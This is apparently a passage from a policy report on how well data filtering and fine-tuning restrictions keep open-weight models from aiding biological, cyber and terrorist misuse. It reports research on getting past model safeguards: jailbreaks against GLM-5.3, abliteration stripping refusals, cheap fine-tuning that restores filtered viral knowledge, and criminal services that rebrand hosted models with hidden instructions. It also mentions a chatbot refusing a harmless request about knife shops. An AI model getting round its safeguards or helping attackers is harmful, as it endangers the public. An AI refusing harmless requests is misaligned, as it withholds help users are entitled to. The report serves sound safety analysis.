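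OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss shows that mild filtering may have no measurable effect. The company had removed some hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. Half the data still gives a large model many chances to learn the same facts. OpenAI reasoned that if removing half the biology text made so little difference, adding more might not help an adversary much either. It also acknowledged that restoring the documents it had removed entirely might be more effective than its own attack.

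### Do filters work better in larger models?

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were much smaller than gpt-oss-120b. Two 2026 studies examined how the effect of filtering changes as models grow, but both used even smaller models. The studies tried to keep out medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology, because models this small have too little knowledge of weapons for anyone to measure the effect directly.

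Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They removed medical words and passages from the training data but kept the rest of each document. An unfiltered model could match the medical ability of the largest filtered model with about one 7,000th of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the unfiltered model needed about one 30th. Both methods worked better as the models grew.

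The filtered models still learned to refuse medical questions, and did so better than an unfiltered one. This is encouraging because Maini and colleagues had found that removing harmful text made a model's refusals slightly less durable. It seems possible to keep facts from a model and still teach it to recognise the subject.

The figure of 7,000 describes how much less the model learned in pretraining, not how much work an adversary must do to catch up. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured that work by counting how many tokens of medical papers a filtered model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

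They also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching the model to be bad at medicine. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on medical text. In its simplest form, that step is

θ′ = θ + c · η · ∇L(θ)

where θ is the model's weights, L is its error in predicting medical text, and ∇L shows how the error changes with each weight. Ordinary training subtracts this term to reduce the error, while here the researchers added it. The constant η sets the usual size of a step, and c makes the reverse step larger. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text undid each defence.

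| Model size (weights) | Removing documents | Removing words and passages | Removing documents, then unlearning | Removing documents, with reverse steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The reverse steps made the filter about 20 times as hard to undo in the largest model and three times as hard in the smallest. Unlearning, which is applied after pretraining to suppress the subject, added little at any model size. The reverse steps weakened the models somewhat in biology, the nearest subject the researchers wanted to keep, but much less than in medicine.

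Yet these token counts are all small. Even two million tokens is less than 1% of the text that the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because the models, filters and measures all differed. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical writing, while *Deep Ignorance* tested factual knowledge. A model may pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it learns what they contain. Still, anyone who cites 300 million tokens as the amount needed to undo a filter should know that another reasonable measure gave 100,000.

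The models in these experiments are all far smaller than the best open-weight models. Results improve with size, but the evidence for this comes from tests of medical knowledge in models with at most 1.8 billion weights. In *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute considers filtering one of the most promising safeguards for open-weight models, though filtering was not always durable in specialised protein models.

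### From test scores to the laboratory

All the measurements so far are of models answering questions. Researchers have begun to measure uplift more directly, by giving models to people.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave on-screen biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Some could use several leading AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to 17%, a little more than threefold. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

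Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. On a test of practical virology, novices with AI scored 28%, compared with 22% for the experts and 5% for novices without AI. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may have lowered their scores. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices were probably not using them as well as they could.

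AI made no clear difference on one long task in which the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper. Novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that supplying the paper removed the hardest part of the work. If so, some of the uplift on other tasks came from help with finding information rather than help with using it.

The study also raises doubts about refusals in hosted models. Among the participants with AI, 89.6% gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the tasks were stand-ins for dangerous work and many may not have looked harmful enough to refuse, and a participant who met a refusal might not have mentioned it. But if people can get this much help from hosted models, restricting the fine-tuning of open ones denies them less help.

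The results were very different in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a trial with 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, who worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models, and the judges didn't know who was in which group. The tasks stood in for the laboratory skills needed to produce a virus. The companies' safety classifiers were switched off, so the trial came closer to measuring the models' capabilities than the help they would ordinarily give.

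Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models gave useful instructions for routine procedures but often made mistakes when participants asked them to choose specific materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

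The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real effect of AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. When they pooled the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They planned this analysis only after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

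The two studies used overlapping sets of models from the same period, yet one found a large benefit and the other a small and uncertain one. The most likely reason is that laboratory work requires manual skill and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong, which novices can't easily learn from text. A high score on a written test is therefore poor evidence that a model will get a novice through the practical work, but a low score is better evidence that it won't, because a model that can't answer the questions has less help to offer in the lab. This makes OpenAI's use of tests to argue that gpt-oss was fairly safe more justified than using them to prove that a newer model is dangerous.

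We can learn little about skilled people from either study. A lack of manual skills held the novices back, but a trained biologist already has those skills and may need only the specialist advice that models are good at giving. It is also harder to draw conclusions about chemical weapons, because the novice studies covered only biology.

### How much help a restriction can take away

The trial's results can be used to set rough limits on the benefit of a restriction. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten groups are trying to cause an epidemic and each has a 0.5% chance of succeeding without AI. Suppose also that a restriction stops them from using AI but not from trying. The table shows the chance that at least one group succeeds if AI multiplies each group's chance by 1, 1.4 or 2.6. These correspond roughly to no effect, the trial's central estimate and the top of its plausible range.

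| Effect of AI on each group's chance | No restriction | Restriction stops two groups from using AI | Restriction stops all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 1 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| × 1.4 | 6.8% | 6.4% | 4.9% |
| × 2.6 | 12.3% | 10.8% | 4.9% |

Even a perfect restriction leaves the 4.9% risk that existed without AI. At the trial's central estimate, a restriction that most groups can evade, such as a refusal in a downloadable model, reduces the risk by less than half a percentage point. A filter that removed the knowledge from every copy would come closer to the figures in the last column, unless the groups could supply the missing text or use an unfiltered model.

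The table also holds the effect of AI fixed, but the trial tested models that are now more than a year old. If newer models help more with practical work, the danger is closer to that in the table's lower rows, where stopping even two groups prevents more harm. Repeating the trial with current models, and with some participants who already have laboratory training, would show how much the danger has changed.

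## Do they work better for specialised biological models?

The models in those trials were chatbots, which describe biology in words. Specialised biological models work directly on DNA and protein sequences, and researchers use them to predict the effects of mutations or to design new molecules. One expert in Uuk and colleagues' survey expected restrictions to achieve more for such design tools than for general-purpose models. This is plausible because few people need the tools and developers can identify viral genomes much more reliably than dangerous passages in ordinary text. But many of the tools, and most of the sequences, are already public.

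### What genome and protein models do

DNA is a string of four chemical letters, and proteins are chains built from about 20 kinds of amino acid. A genome model learns from DNA much as a language model learns from text. Evo 2, which Brixi, Durrant and colleagues introduced in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2025), is one of the most capable. It learned to predict each letter from the ones before it, using 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. ESM-2, an older family of protein models, learned to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences.

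This training is useful because evolution tends to remove harmful mutations, so damaged sequences are rare in nature and the model gives them low probabilities. Researchers can therefore estimate the effect of a mutation without any laboratory measurements:

score = log p(mutated sequence) − log p(original sequence)

A very negative score suggests that the mutation does damage. The model can also use its probabilities to write new sequences.

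Much of the fine-tuning of these models is beneficial. Arc Institute's *Evo 2: One Year Later* describes fine-tuning Evo 2 to design bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and might treat antibiotic-resistant infections. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that sixteen of the phages designed with Evo models worked in the laboratory. They found no published case of anyone using AI to design a new human pathogen and then showing that it worked.

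Genome and protein models don't refuse requests, so fine-tuning has no refusals to remove. A chatbot can refuse because the wording of a request may reveal what the user wants. Chan and colleagues point out that a biological model has no notion of intent. A vaccine designer and an attacker might submit the same viral protein and ask for the same prediction, and the model would have no way to distinguish them from the sequence. Safeguards therefore have to limit the model's knowledge or who can use it.

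### Leaving viruses out

The usual safeguard is filtering the pretraining data. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. When Brixi and colleagues tested the model, its scores for mutated proteins from human viruses did not correlate with how well those proteins functioned, and attempts to make it produce such proteins gave effectively random results. The developers released the model's weights, code and training data publicly, with a warning that further training "may circumvent" the safeguard.

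The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, filtered viral sequences out of its training data. The public website for AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, blocks predictions for certain viral proteins. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model that its developers deliberately trained on viruses. They judged the risk low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses infect humans.

Filtering does not always remove the ability it targets. Chan and colleagues cite tests in which ESM3 often reconstructed known hazardous proteins despite the filtering, even without fine-tuning.

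### Two attempts to put the knowledge back

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned the version of Evo 2 with 7 billion weights on the genomes of 110 harmful viruses that infect humans. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on bacteriophages. They measured how well each version predicted viral genomes using

perplexity = exp(−average log p)

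where p is the probability the model gave to each correct letter. A model that always knew the next letter would score 1, and one that guessed evenly among the four would score 4. The table shows the median scores.

| Version of Evo 2 | On the 110 viruses used for fine-tuning | On 12 other human viruses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.84 | 3.83 |
| Fine-tuned on bacteriophages | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Fine-tuned on human viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 |

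The original was hardly better than guessing. Fine-tuning on human viruses greatly improved the model's performance on those viruses but helped much less with others. On the 12 unfamiliar viruses, the fine-tuned model's advantage over the bacteriophage version was not statistically significant. Part of its improvement over the original may also be unrelated to viruses. To save computing power, Black and colleagues had shortened the stretch of DNA the model could read at once from a million letters to 4,096. They suspect this damaged the model and that any further training repaired some of the damage.

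They also tested whether the models could identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus escape antibodies. None of the versions had been trained on that virus. The score is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen escape mutation above a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gets 0.5. The original and bacteriophage versions did no better than guessing, and the version fine-tuned on human viruses scored 0.59. A purpose-built tool called EVEscape scored 0.8. Someone who wanted this ability would do better to use EVEscape than to fine-tune Evo 2, although a fine-tuned general model might help with more tasks.

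Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, ran a larger set of tests, called BioRiskEval, on the same version of Evo 2. They found that recovery depended on how closely related the viruses were. After fine-tuning on some species in a genus (a group of closely related species), the model could predict genetic sequences from another species in that genus about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. The fine-tuning took 0.72 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, or about $3 at an assumed rental price of $4 an hour.

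The model generalised much less easily from one genus to another. In one virus family, 1,000 steps of training reduced perplexity on the missing genus by only about 20%. In another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference. A developer therefore achieves very little by leaving out a single species, but may achieve more by leaving out whole families.

Wei and colleagues also tested how well the model's scores matched laboratory measurements of mutated viral proteins. The average correlation rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after 28.9 hours on an H100, which costs about $116 at the same price. They describe the resulting ability as modest and not readily exploitable.

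They then tried to show that Evo 2 already contained some of this knowledge before fine-tuning. They trained a linear probe on a small number of laboratory measurements to make predictions from the original model's activations, and it reached a correlation of 0.159. But the same method reached about two-thirds of that score with Llama-3.1-8B, a chat model with no special training on DNA. Much of the probe's success therefore seems to come from the measurements used to train it rather than from knowledge of viruses in Evo 2.

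### The missing comparison

Neither study could say how much of the safeguard had gone, because nobody had trained an unfiltered version of Evo 2. The quantity they needed was

share recovered = (score after fine-tuning − filtered score) / (unfiltered score − filtered score)

where the unfiltered score comes from a model of the same size and design, trained in the same way but with the viruses left in. With the correlations from BioRiskEval, the top of the fraction is 0.164 − 0.034 = 0.13. If an unfiltered Evo 2 would have scored 0.164, fine-tuning recovered everything. If it would have scored 0.40, fine-tuning recovered only 36%, and the filter was still doing most of its work.

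Wei and colleagues used ESM-2 as a substitute for an unfiltered Evo 2 and found that the fine-tuned Evo 2 nearly matched it. But ESM-2 is a protein model with a different design and training data, and it is weaker on viral proteins than several other protein models. Nearly matching it therefore doesn't show that Evo 2 recovered everything the filter removed.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) solved this problem in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* by training the models themselves. They used the ESM-2 design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. At each size, they trained one model on the full dataset and others with some or all viral proteins removed, keeping the amount of training the same.

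Filtering worked well at first. The filtered models were worse at filling in hidden parts of viral proteins and, at the larger sizes, at predicting the effects of viral mutations. Their performance on other proteins barely changed. The effect also grew with model size. From 8 million to 3 billion weights, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99% as much for other proteins.

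The filter could also be narrow. In the model with 650 million weights, leaving out only the proteins of human-infecting viruses (0.11% of the training entries) had nearly two-thirds of the effect of leaving out all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8%). This supports the idea that developers can define the dangerous data precisely.

But after fine-tuning on the missing proteins, the models performed as well as their unfiltered counterparts, on average. The table shows the cost of the computing needed, assuming, as Maiwald and colleagues do, that an H100 costs $4 an hour. The first cost column is for the group of viral proteins that took the most training to recover in the 650-million-weight model.

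| Model size (weights) | Cost to recover filling in viral proteins | Cost to recover predicting viral mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | $1–1.50 | under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14–15 | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | $47–79 | $16–23 |

For the largest model, the more demanding recovery needed at most about 1.3 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the amount used in pretraining. The filtered language models that O'Brien and colleagues tested were still substantially resistant after an attack that was about as demanding. The models and tests were too different for a direct comparison, but these results are the opposite of what one would expect if filtering worked better for specialised models.

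Maiwald and colleagues suggest that recovery could become expensive for much larger models. Their largest model was 4.6 times the size of their second largest, and recovery cost three to six times as much. If costs kept rising at that rate, recovery would cost roughly $300 to $1,600 for a model with 40 billion weights, the size of the largest Evo 2. Two models of one design are weak evidence for this extrapolation, but even $1,600 would not stop a criminal group.

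A careless user might also undo part of the filter. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its average correlation for viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model as it was before any fine-tuning. The recovery was only partial, because the unfiltered model also improved with the same training, and the filtered model closed only 33% of the gap on a separate set of viral tests. Still, a laboratory studying human enzymes could end up with a model that is better at viruses than its developer intended, without using any viral data.

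The study has important weaknesses. The researchers trained each model only once. In the largest model, a single family of viruses accounted for most of the filter's effect, and for some other families, filtering made almost no difference to predictions about mutations. The tests measure knowledge of viral proteins, and nobody has established how a better score translates into a greater ability to cause harm.

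### Locking the weights

A developer could also alter the finished model so that fine-tuning works poorly. *Safeguarding open-weight genomic foundation models through weight locking* (Karatzikos, Vasilopoulou and colleagues, 2026) tests this on Evo 1, the predecessor of Evo 2. Weight locking changes the model's weights to interfere with later training while preserving its normal behaviour. Unlike TAR and SEAM, it was not designed around particular harmful material.

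Chan and colleagues, who include three of the lock's developers, attacked the locked model and measured its performance on three virology tasks. Ordinary full fine-tuning made it significantly worse at two of them, and LoRA produced no improvement. An attacker who understood the lock recovered some ability on a task that involves predicting whether a virus causes disease, but needed more computing power. The team recommends the lock only as a supplement to other safeguards.

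The lock is promising against people who use standard software and give up when it fails. The test is weak evidence about a determined adversary, because it covered one older model and the informed attack partly succeeded. The lock would presumably also obstruct honest fine-tuning, including the kind that produced the bacteriophages. A developer could give trusted laboratories an unlocked copy, but would have to decide whom to trust and keep that copy from leaking.

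### Controlling the data and the models

If fine-tuning can restore what a filter removes, the remaining option is to make the data or the model hard to get. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting biological data into five levels. The lowest level, which covers the vast majority of data, would have no restrictions. The highest would cover measurements of how changes to potential pandemic viruses make them more dangerous. All six researchers who wrote the Evo 2 study (Black and colleagues) also helped write the proposal.

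At the middle levels, researchers would have to prove who they are, and the data provider would log what they did. At the top two, they would bring their code to the data inside a secure computing system, and only checked results could leave. The system could also stop them from taking the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous material.

The rules would apply only to new data, since nobody can recall what is already public. The proposal therefore depends on which data matters most. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that sequences alone reveal relatively little about how a virus behaves, and that dangerous abilities depend more on laboratory measurements, many of which haven't been made yet. They acknowledge that some models predict the fitness of viruses from sequences alone. The models in the protein study also recovered their abilities from public sequences, without such measurements.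 If sequences are also enough for the worst abilities, controls on new data will come too late for every virus that scientists have already sequenced.

However, the same study gives some support for controlling data. Filtering one set of viruses out of the training data mostly affected the model's performance on those viruses, and Wei and colleagues found that learning transferred poorly between distantly related viruses. An adversary who wants a model to understand a new kind of virus may therefore need data on it or its close relatives, which a laboratory could withhold.

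Controls on the models themselves would cover more. *Position: Restricted Release of Advanced Biological Models Safeguards Biosecurity* (2025) argues that only a small community of researchers legitimately needs the most advanced models, so developers should give them only to trusted institutions. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (2026) recommends testing what a model could do with additional biological data before the model becomes widely available. For Evo 2, that would have meant fine-tuning on viruses before releasing the weights.

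Such controls would depart sharply from current practice. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Of the leading tools that the surveyors examined closely and considered potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source.

### What virus researchers would lose

Vaccine designers need models with knowledge of viruses. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein models to predict which variants would escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Black and colleagues warn that limiting a model's knowledge of viruses could slow this work, particularly in an epidemic, when speed matters most.

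A filter on a downloadable model hinders these researchers relatively little and provides little security, because a virologist can fine-tune the model on viral proteins for less than $80 and get most of the missing ability back. The filter mainly hinders laboratories without the skills to do this.

Access controls are harder to get around and therefore burden researchers more. Bloomfield and colleagues report that when the US National Institutes of Health began to screen requests for human genetic data, its committees could take months, some decisions seemed arbitrary, and scientists found it difficult or impossible to appeal. The proposal would guarantee a quick decision and an independent appeal, and would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. Under the proposal, the US Congress would also pay for a secure computing system, since small laboratories could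 not afford one powerful enough to train AI models.

The outbreak exemption would cover emergency work, but researchers who want to design vaccines before a virus starts to spread would still need access under the ordinary rules. A delay of several months might lead some of them to study something else.

### Was the expert right?

The protein study gives some support to the expert's view, because filtering reduced the models' ability with viral proteins while sparing almost everything else. But that ability was easy to restore, at least in models with up to 3 billion weights.

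These tools have few, skilled users, but that also helps less than it seems to. It makes vetting practical, since a developer might have to check thousands of laboratories instead of hundreds of thousands of customers. But someone able to turn a protein model's output into a real virus probably has, or can hire, the skill to fine-tune the model. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says that filtering slows or deters adversaries but doesn't block them when the data and weights are public, and that fine-tuning has historically taken time and skill. That obstacle is shrinking because AI agents can now do much of the programming.

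Restrictions on fine-tuning therefore prevent very little for models that are already public. Anyone can download the original ESM-2, and an adversary who can use an unfiltered model doesn't have to undo a filter. The expert's expectation is more plausible for unreleased models and measurements. Clinics and many thousands of other businesses would lose something useful if they couldn't fine-tune chatbots, but most people would never notice a restriction on a model trained to predict how viruses become more transmissible. Vetted scientists could still use such a model, though some might misuse it, and Chan and colleagues warn that insiders can bypass identity checks and monitoring. The protection would also last only as long as everyone with a copy of the model kept it secret.

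## What do they achieve against cyberattacks and terrorism?

Developers can exclude viruses from a genome model's training data because someone can list them, but nobody can draw up a similar list for hacking. To repair a flaw in a program, a defender has to find it and often has to show how an attacker could exploit it. An attacker does the same work and then uses the result, so training data that teaches defense also teaches attack. Much ordinary programming material teaches both as well.

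Security fixes can also help attackers. Mozilla publishes the code for some fixes to its Firefox browser before the updates reach users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could take advantage of the delay. It produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. Engineers need much the same ability to check that a fix is complete.

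A ban on fine-tuning models for security work would mainly stop defenders, since criminals would ignore it. *XekRung Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a cybersecurity model that Alibaba's security laboratory built through further pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. China's government has instead tried to sort products by purpose, which is easier than sorting what a model has learned. Export controls that it proposed in October 2026 would ban exports of technology for generating malware with AI but only restrict exports of AI tools for discovering flaws, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

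### What Moonshot removed from Kimi

The Chinese company Moonshot AI has published an unusually direct test of how much data filtering can do. Its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. As post-training increased, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning exercises. Moonshot removed both for the public release and kept the general programming tasks.

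Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. Its in-house test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and allowed three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026) gives the results in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
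| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model's success rate was still 47.7 percentage points higher than K3's, compared with 57.2 points higher without the removal, so about five-sixths of the improvement remained. Some of that may come from security material that the filter missed. The rest presumably comes from better general programming ability, which Moonshot could not remove without making the model worse for most of its customers.

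The effect on an adversary is even smaller, because adversaries can choose among models. Without the removal, the best open-weight score in the table would have been 90.5%, instead of DeepSeek's 85.7%. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is an argument about marginal risk, and it has the same weakness as the one OpenAI made for gpt-oss.

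An outside test confirms that the released model still has a lot of ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran it on three cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the model did about as well as a closed model that Anthropic had released in June, a level no open-weight model had reached before. Neither model completed the hardest range.

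Nobody appears to have published a test of whether fine-tuning restores the missing 9.5 points. It plausibly could, because K3.1 Pro is a further-trained K3, so the removal presumably left K3's original pretraining untouched, whereas the filtered models in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments had never seen the missing material. But OpenAI's attempt to improve gpt-oss by training it on hacking puzzles achieved very little.

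K3's size is a modest obstacle. Its 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes when stored at four bits each, so just holding the model requires 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Renting those would cost $72 an hour at the $4 per chip assumed earlier, and training would need more chips. A hobbyist couldn't do this on a home computer, but a criminal group could easily afford it. The group would have little reason to bother, though, when it could get about half of the missing points by downloading DeepSeek's model.

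### Models that rarely refuse to hack

Restrictions meant to protect refusals have even less to protect here, because several leading open-weight models hardly refuse to help with hacking. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit group, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 helped to develop attacks without refusing when AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), tested it. The original gpt-oss did not refuse OpenAI's hacking tasks either.

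GLM-5.3 has some safeguards, but in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts without fine-tuning the model. The same attempts failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so they have an interest in the comparison. But their account of GLM-5.3 fits what other groups found with similar models.

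A rule that stopped all fine-tuning of these models would leave nearly all of this help available. Accidentally weakening the refusals of the clinic's note-taking model would also make little difference, because a hacker who wanted a cooperative model could already download a better one.

### How long a closed model stays ahead

Restrictions on closed models can at least delay misuse, because open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI put that lag at six to seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* names GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model at the time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a slightly shorter range for the hacking lag. The lag for general ability was about four months in May, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

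| Estimate | Open-weight models | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | The leading models of the time | 6–10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 |

The last figure is the time between the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June and the publication of Kimi's weights in November. The estimates use different tests, so they don't show whether the gap widened or narrowed during 2026. AISI thinks the gap has stayed broadly the same.

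The value of such a delay depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose that a new model can find a set of flaws that older models miss, and that defenders with early access repair a fixed share r of the remaining flaws each month. After t months, the share still open to attack is

share left = (1 − r)ᵗ

If r is 10%, an invented figure, 48% of the flaws remain after seven months, 66% after four months and 95% after two weeks. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for roughly two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

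Anthropic tried to use the delay this way in spring 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders before making a model of that kind generally available. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, and judge that GLM-5.3 gave everyone comparable ability about five months later. Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the repair, and the Firefox experiment suggests that publishing a repair can start a race between attackers exploiting the flaw and users installing the repair. AISI warned in July that defenders had only "a short window to prepare" (quoted in Import AI, 2026).

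Restrictions on fine-tuning provide only part of this benefit. The delay comes from keeping the weights private, vetting users and making the hosted model refuse harmful requests. If a company forbids fine-tuning but its ordinary model helps a hacker, the hacker isn't delayed.

### What criminals have used

Sellers of criminal AI services have good reason to exaggerate how special their models are. The best-known early service, WormGPT, appeared in 2023. Its seller said it was GPT-J, an open model, with extra training on material about malware. If so, it was real malicious fine-tuning, though of a small model that was already two years old.

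Later services used the WormGPT name to attract customers. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two of them and concluded that they ran on existing models, xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral. It thought the sellers had changed the models' instructions and possibly done some fine-tuning. A restriction on fine-tuning would not stop a service that only gives someone else's hosted model a new name and hidden instructions. The company hosting the model could shut that service down by closing an account.

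The investigation of 212 malicious services mentioned earlier supports the same conclusion. Many of the services probably ran the same few models under different names, and the operators who picked models without safeguards didn't need to train anything themselves.

The most serious documented cases involve ordinary hosted models. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November 2025 it reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the same tool against about 30 targets and broken into a few. Anthropic had not released the model's weights, and neither attacker needed to retrain the model.

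These cases are a strongly selected sample, because Anthropic can see what happens on its own servers, but no company can see what a criminal does with a downloaded model on a private machine. Skilled groups may be fine-tuning models unnoticed. Still, nothing in the known cases suggests that a lack of fine-tuning held attackers back. They had a capable model, and their difficulty was getting it to comply with their requests for long enough without losing the account.

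The experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues expected fine-tuning restrictions to do least for critical sectors, and this evidence mostly supports them. It also suggests that monitoring hosted models is worthwhile, since serious attackers chose to use them despite the risk of detection. Nobody has shown that attackers give up after losing access. According to a Lawfare commentary, the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, no longer believe that anyone can confine these abilities to well-meaning users.

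### Measuring help for terrorists

Terrorism covers much more than hacking, and ordinary models do refuse many requests about it, so safeguards have more to protect. Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit, published the first benchmark built for this subject in July 2026. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) describes testing 27 leading models on almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist uses. Each prompt was a single question in English with no follow-up, and together they covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse that the organisation had listed.

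Around a third of the answers gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. Models fully refused 57% of the time, so roughly three-quarters of the other answers were useful to an attacker. In 15% of cases, the model began by refusing and then supplied the content, so checking only for an opening refusal would have counted those answers as safe.

| Condition | Requests that models complied with |
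|---|---|
| Identical requests, depending on the purpose the user gave | 17% to 42% |
| First model without safeguards | 89% |
| Second model without safeguards | 100% |

The last two models had lost their refusals through abliteration, which edits weights directly, so a rule limited to fine-tuning would not have covered them. If the prompts were divided evenly, each model received about 90, so the difference between 89% and 100% is about ten answers.

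Tech Against Terrorism found that whether a model was open or closed did not separate the safer models from the less safe ones. Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3 ranked safest. The finding applies only to models as their developers released them, since anyone can alter Falcon3 afterwards.

Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third in some other weapon categories. Developers seem to have focused refusal training on the most obvious dangers. Even a fine-tuning restriction that perfectly preserved those refusals would leave the low refusal rates in other categories unchanged.

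The benchmark measures what models write, but people still have to act on it. The laboratory trial with novices showed that a good written answer can achieve little when the work takes practical skill. Many attacks don't take such skill, but then the attacker may not need much help either. In a separate test of chatbots, Claude declined to give actionable help in 49 of 72 cases, according to Gizmodo's *AI chatbots are mostly helpful when planning public acts of violence*. After noticing a worrying pattern in earlier questions, it refused to say where to buy knives in Dublin. Refusing may have been right, but the location of a knife shop gives an attacker almost no help.

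### Was fine-tuning what attackers lacked?

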